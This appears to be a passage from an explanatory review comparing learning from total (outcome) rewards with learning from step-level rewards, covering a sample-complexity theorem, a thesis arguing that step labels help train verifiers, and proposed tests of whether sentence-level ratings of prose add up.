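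For a given error, the number of attempts in this bound grows as H³, so doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many attempts. This growth is steep but much slower than exponential. Many earlier analyses depended on how well the data covered whole sequences. If a policy is twice as likely as the data to take each of 20 steps, it is about a million times as likely to take all 20. For individual steps, the ratio can stay near 2 if different routes lead back to the same situations. Learning from step rewards also requires this coverage of individual steps, so the researchers conclude that learning from totals is no harder, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

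A small example shows why this works and what it leaves unknown. Suppose a task has an early step, A or B, and a late step, C or D, in any combination.

| | A | B | C | D | Totals for A+C, A+D, B+C, B+D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True step rewards | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3, 2, 2, 1 |
| Alternative step rewards | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3, 2, 2, 1 |

The four totals show that A is better than B and C is better than D, which is enough to choose the best route but not to determine whether A or C is the most valuable step. More data of the same kind would not help, because moving one point from every late step to every early step leaves every total unchanged.

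The theorem bounds errors in a policy's value but does not guarantee recovery of the true step rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note that large errors with opposite signs could cancel within a total. Such errors matter a great deal to an analyst who wants to know which parts of a response a rater liked, though they may not matter to a developer who only wants a better model.

Recovering credit for individual parts is even harder with text. In the example, A and B led to the same situation, so any shift had to be the same for both. Two different beginnings of a response remain different texts, so each can have its own shift, as with the running scores for sentences. The guarantee for training is also weaker. The researchers point out that when a language model writes token by token, the last situation contains the entire text, so covering individual steps essentially means covering whole sequences.

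The result extends to choices between two attempts under the Bradley–Terry model. The bound then contains a factor of e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total, so the factor is about 400 when V is 3. Such factors are common in theoretical work on preferences because a far better response wins nearly every time, so the choices give little information about the size of the gap.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that has to collect its own data. They find that totals are again almost as good as step rewards if a modest amount of data could cover everything the learner might try. Without that condition, totals can be much worse. In a two-step task they construct with d unknown quantities, the number of attempts needed grows roughly with d² for step rewards but exponentially with d for totals.

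### A case for step labels

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that a learner who sees only final answers needs about n / ln n times as many examples as one who sees a correctness label for each of n steps. The ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. For mathematics problems averaging 14.3 steps, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.4, and Guo measured 4.8.

The argument concerns n hypothetical models that succeed equally often, each unusually unreliable at a different step. A model's weak step can be found quickly from step labels but only slowly from final answers. This difference exists only if models can reach the same answers through different reasoning, a condition Guo calls chain non-redundancy.

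The measured ratio is more persuasive than the theorem as stated. The theorem's two error bounds do not produce a ratio of n / ln n by themselves. With 20 steps and 10,000 examples, the bounds differ by a factor of only about 1.5, so the claim depends on the argument about hidden weak steps. Guo also acknowledges that the bounds are not useful for estimating the absolute number of examples at realistic dataset sizes.

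Even if the ratio is right, it doesn't contradict the theorem about totals, because the two results concern different tasks.

| | Jia, Rakhlin and Xie | Guo |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner produces | A policy that earns a high total | A verifier that judges whether a solution is correct |
| What the overall label records | The sum of the step rewards | Whether the final answer is right |
| Main condition | The data cover the steps the policy would take | Models can reach the same answers by different reasoning |
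| Conclusion | Totals are as good as step rewards, up to polynomial factors | Step labels reduce the examples needed by a factor of about n / ln n |

Guo points out that a factor of n / ln n fits within the polynomial factors that the other theorem allows. A developer might therefore not need step labels to train a model to act, but might still save a lot of data by using them to train a model that checks reasoning.

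### Whether ratings of prose add up

One invalid step breaks a proof, so it is natural to score a proof by its weakest step. How to combine sentence scores in ordinary prose is less obvious. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* motivates summing them by suggesting that people evaluate an essay piece by piece and then combine their verdicts, but its experiments do not test whether people do this.

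Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt that a response's overall score is a simple sum of the values of its parts. Kocmi and colleagues found that adding up marked errors ranked translations less well than annotators' overall scores did. Sentences can also affect each other's value, as when two contradict each other, or when rater 3 enjoys praise only if the answer after it is correct.

Parts may also combine into an overall score in different ways. Useful suggestions in a travel guide might roughly add up, while one dangerous instruction in a medical answer could outweigh everything else, as the weakest-link rule implies. A method that applies one rule to both would assign credit wrongly in at least one of them.

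Researchers could test whether the effects of separate faults add up by planting two unrelated ones in a reply, such as a false date and a wrong price. Suppose the clean reply beats a version with either fault alone 73% of the time, which is a log-odds gap of 1. If the effects add up in log-odds, the clean reply should beat the version with both faults 88% of the time. If any false statement spoils the reply completely, the figure should stay at 73%.

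Inferred sentence scores need a separate test against people's judgements of the same sentences. Wu and colleagues' data would suit this test because the same workers marked faults in answers and compared whole answers. Researchers could train a model to score sentences using only the comparisons, then check whether sentences with marked faults score lower than the other sentences in the same answer. If they don't, the sentence scores would be a poor guide to why people prefer an answer, even if the model predicts which one they prefer.
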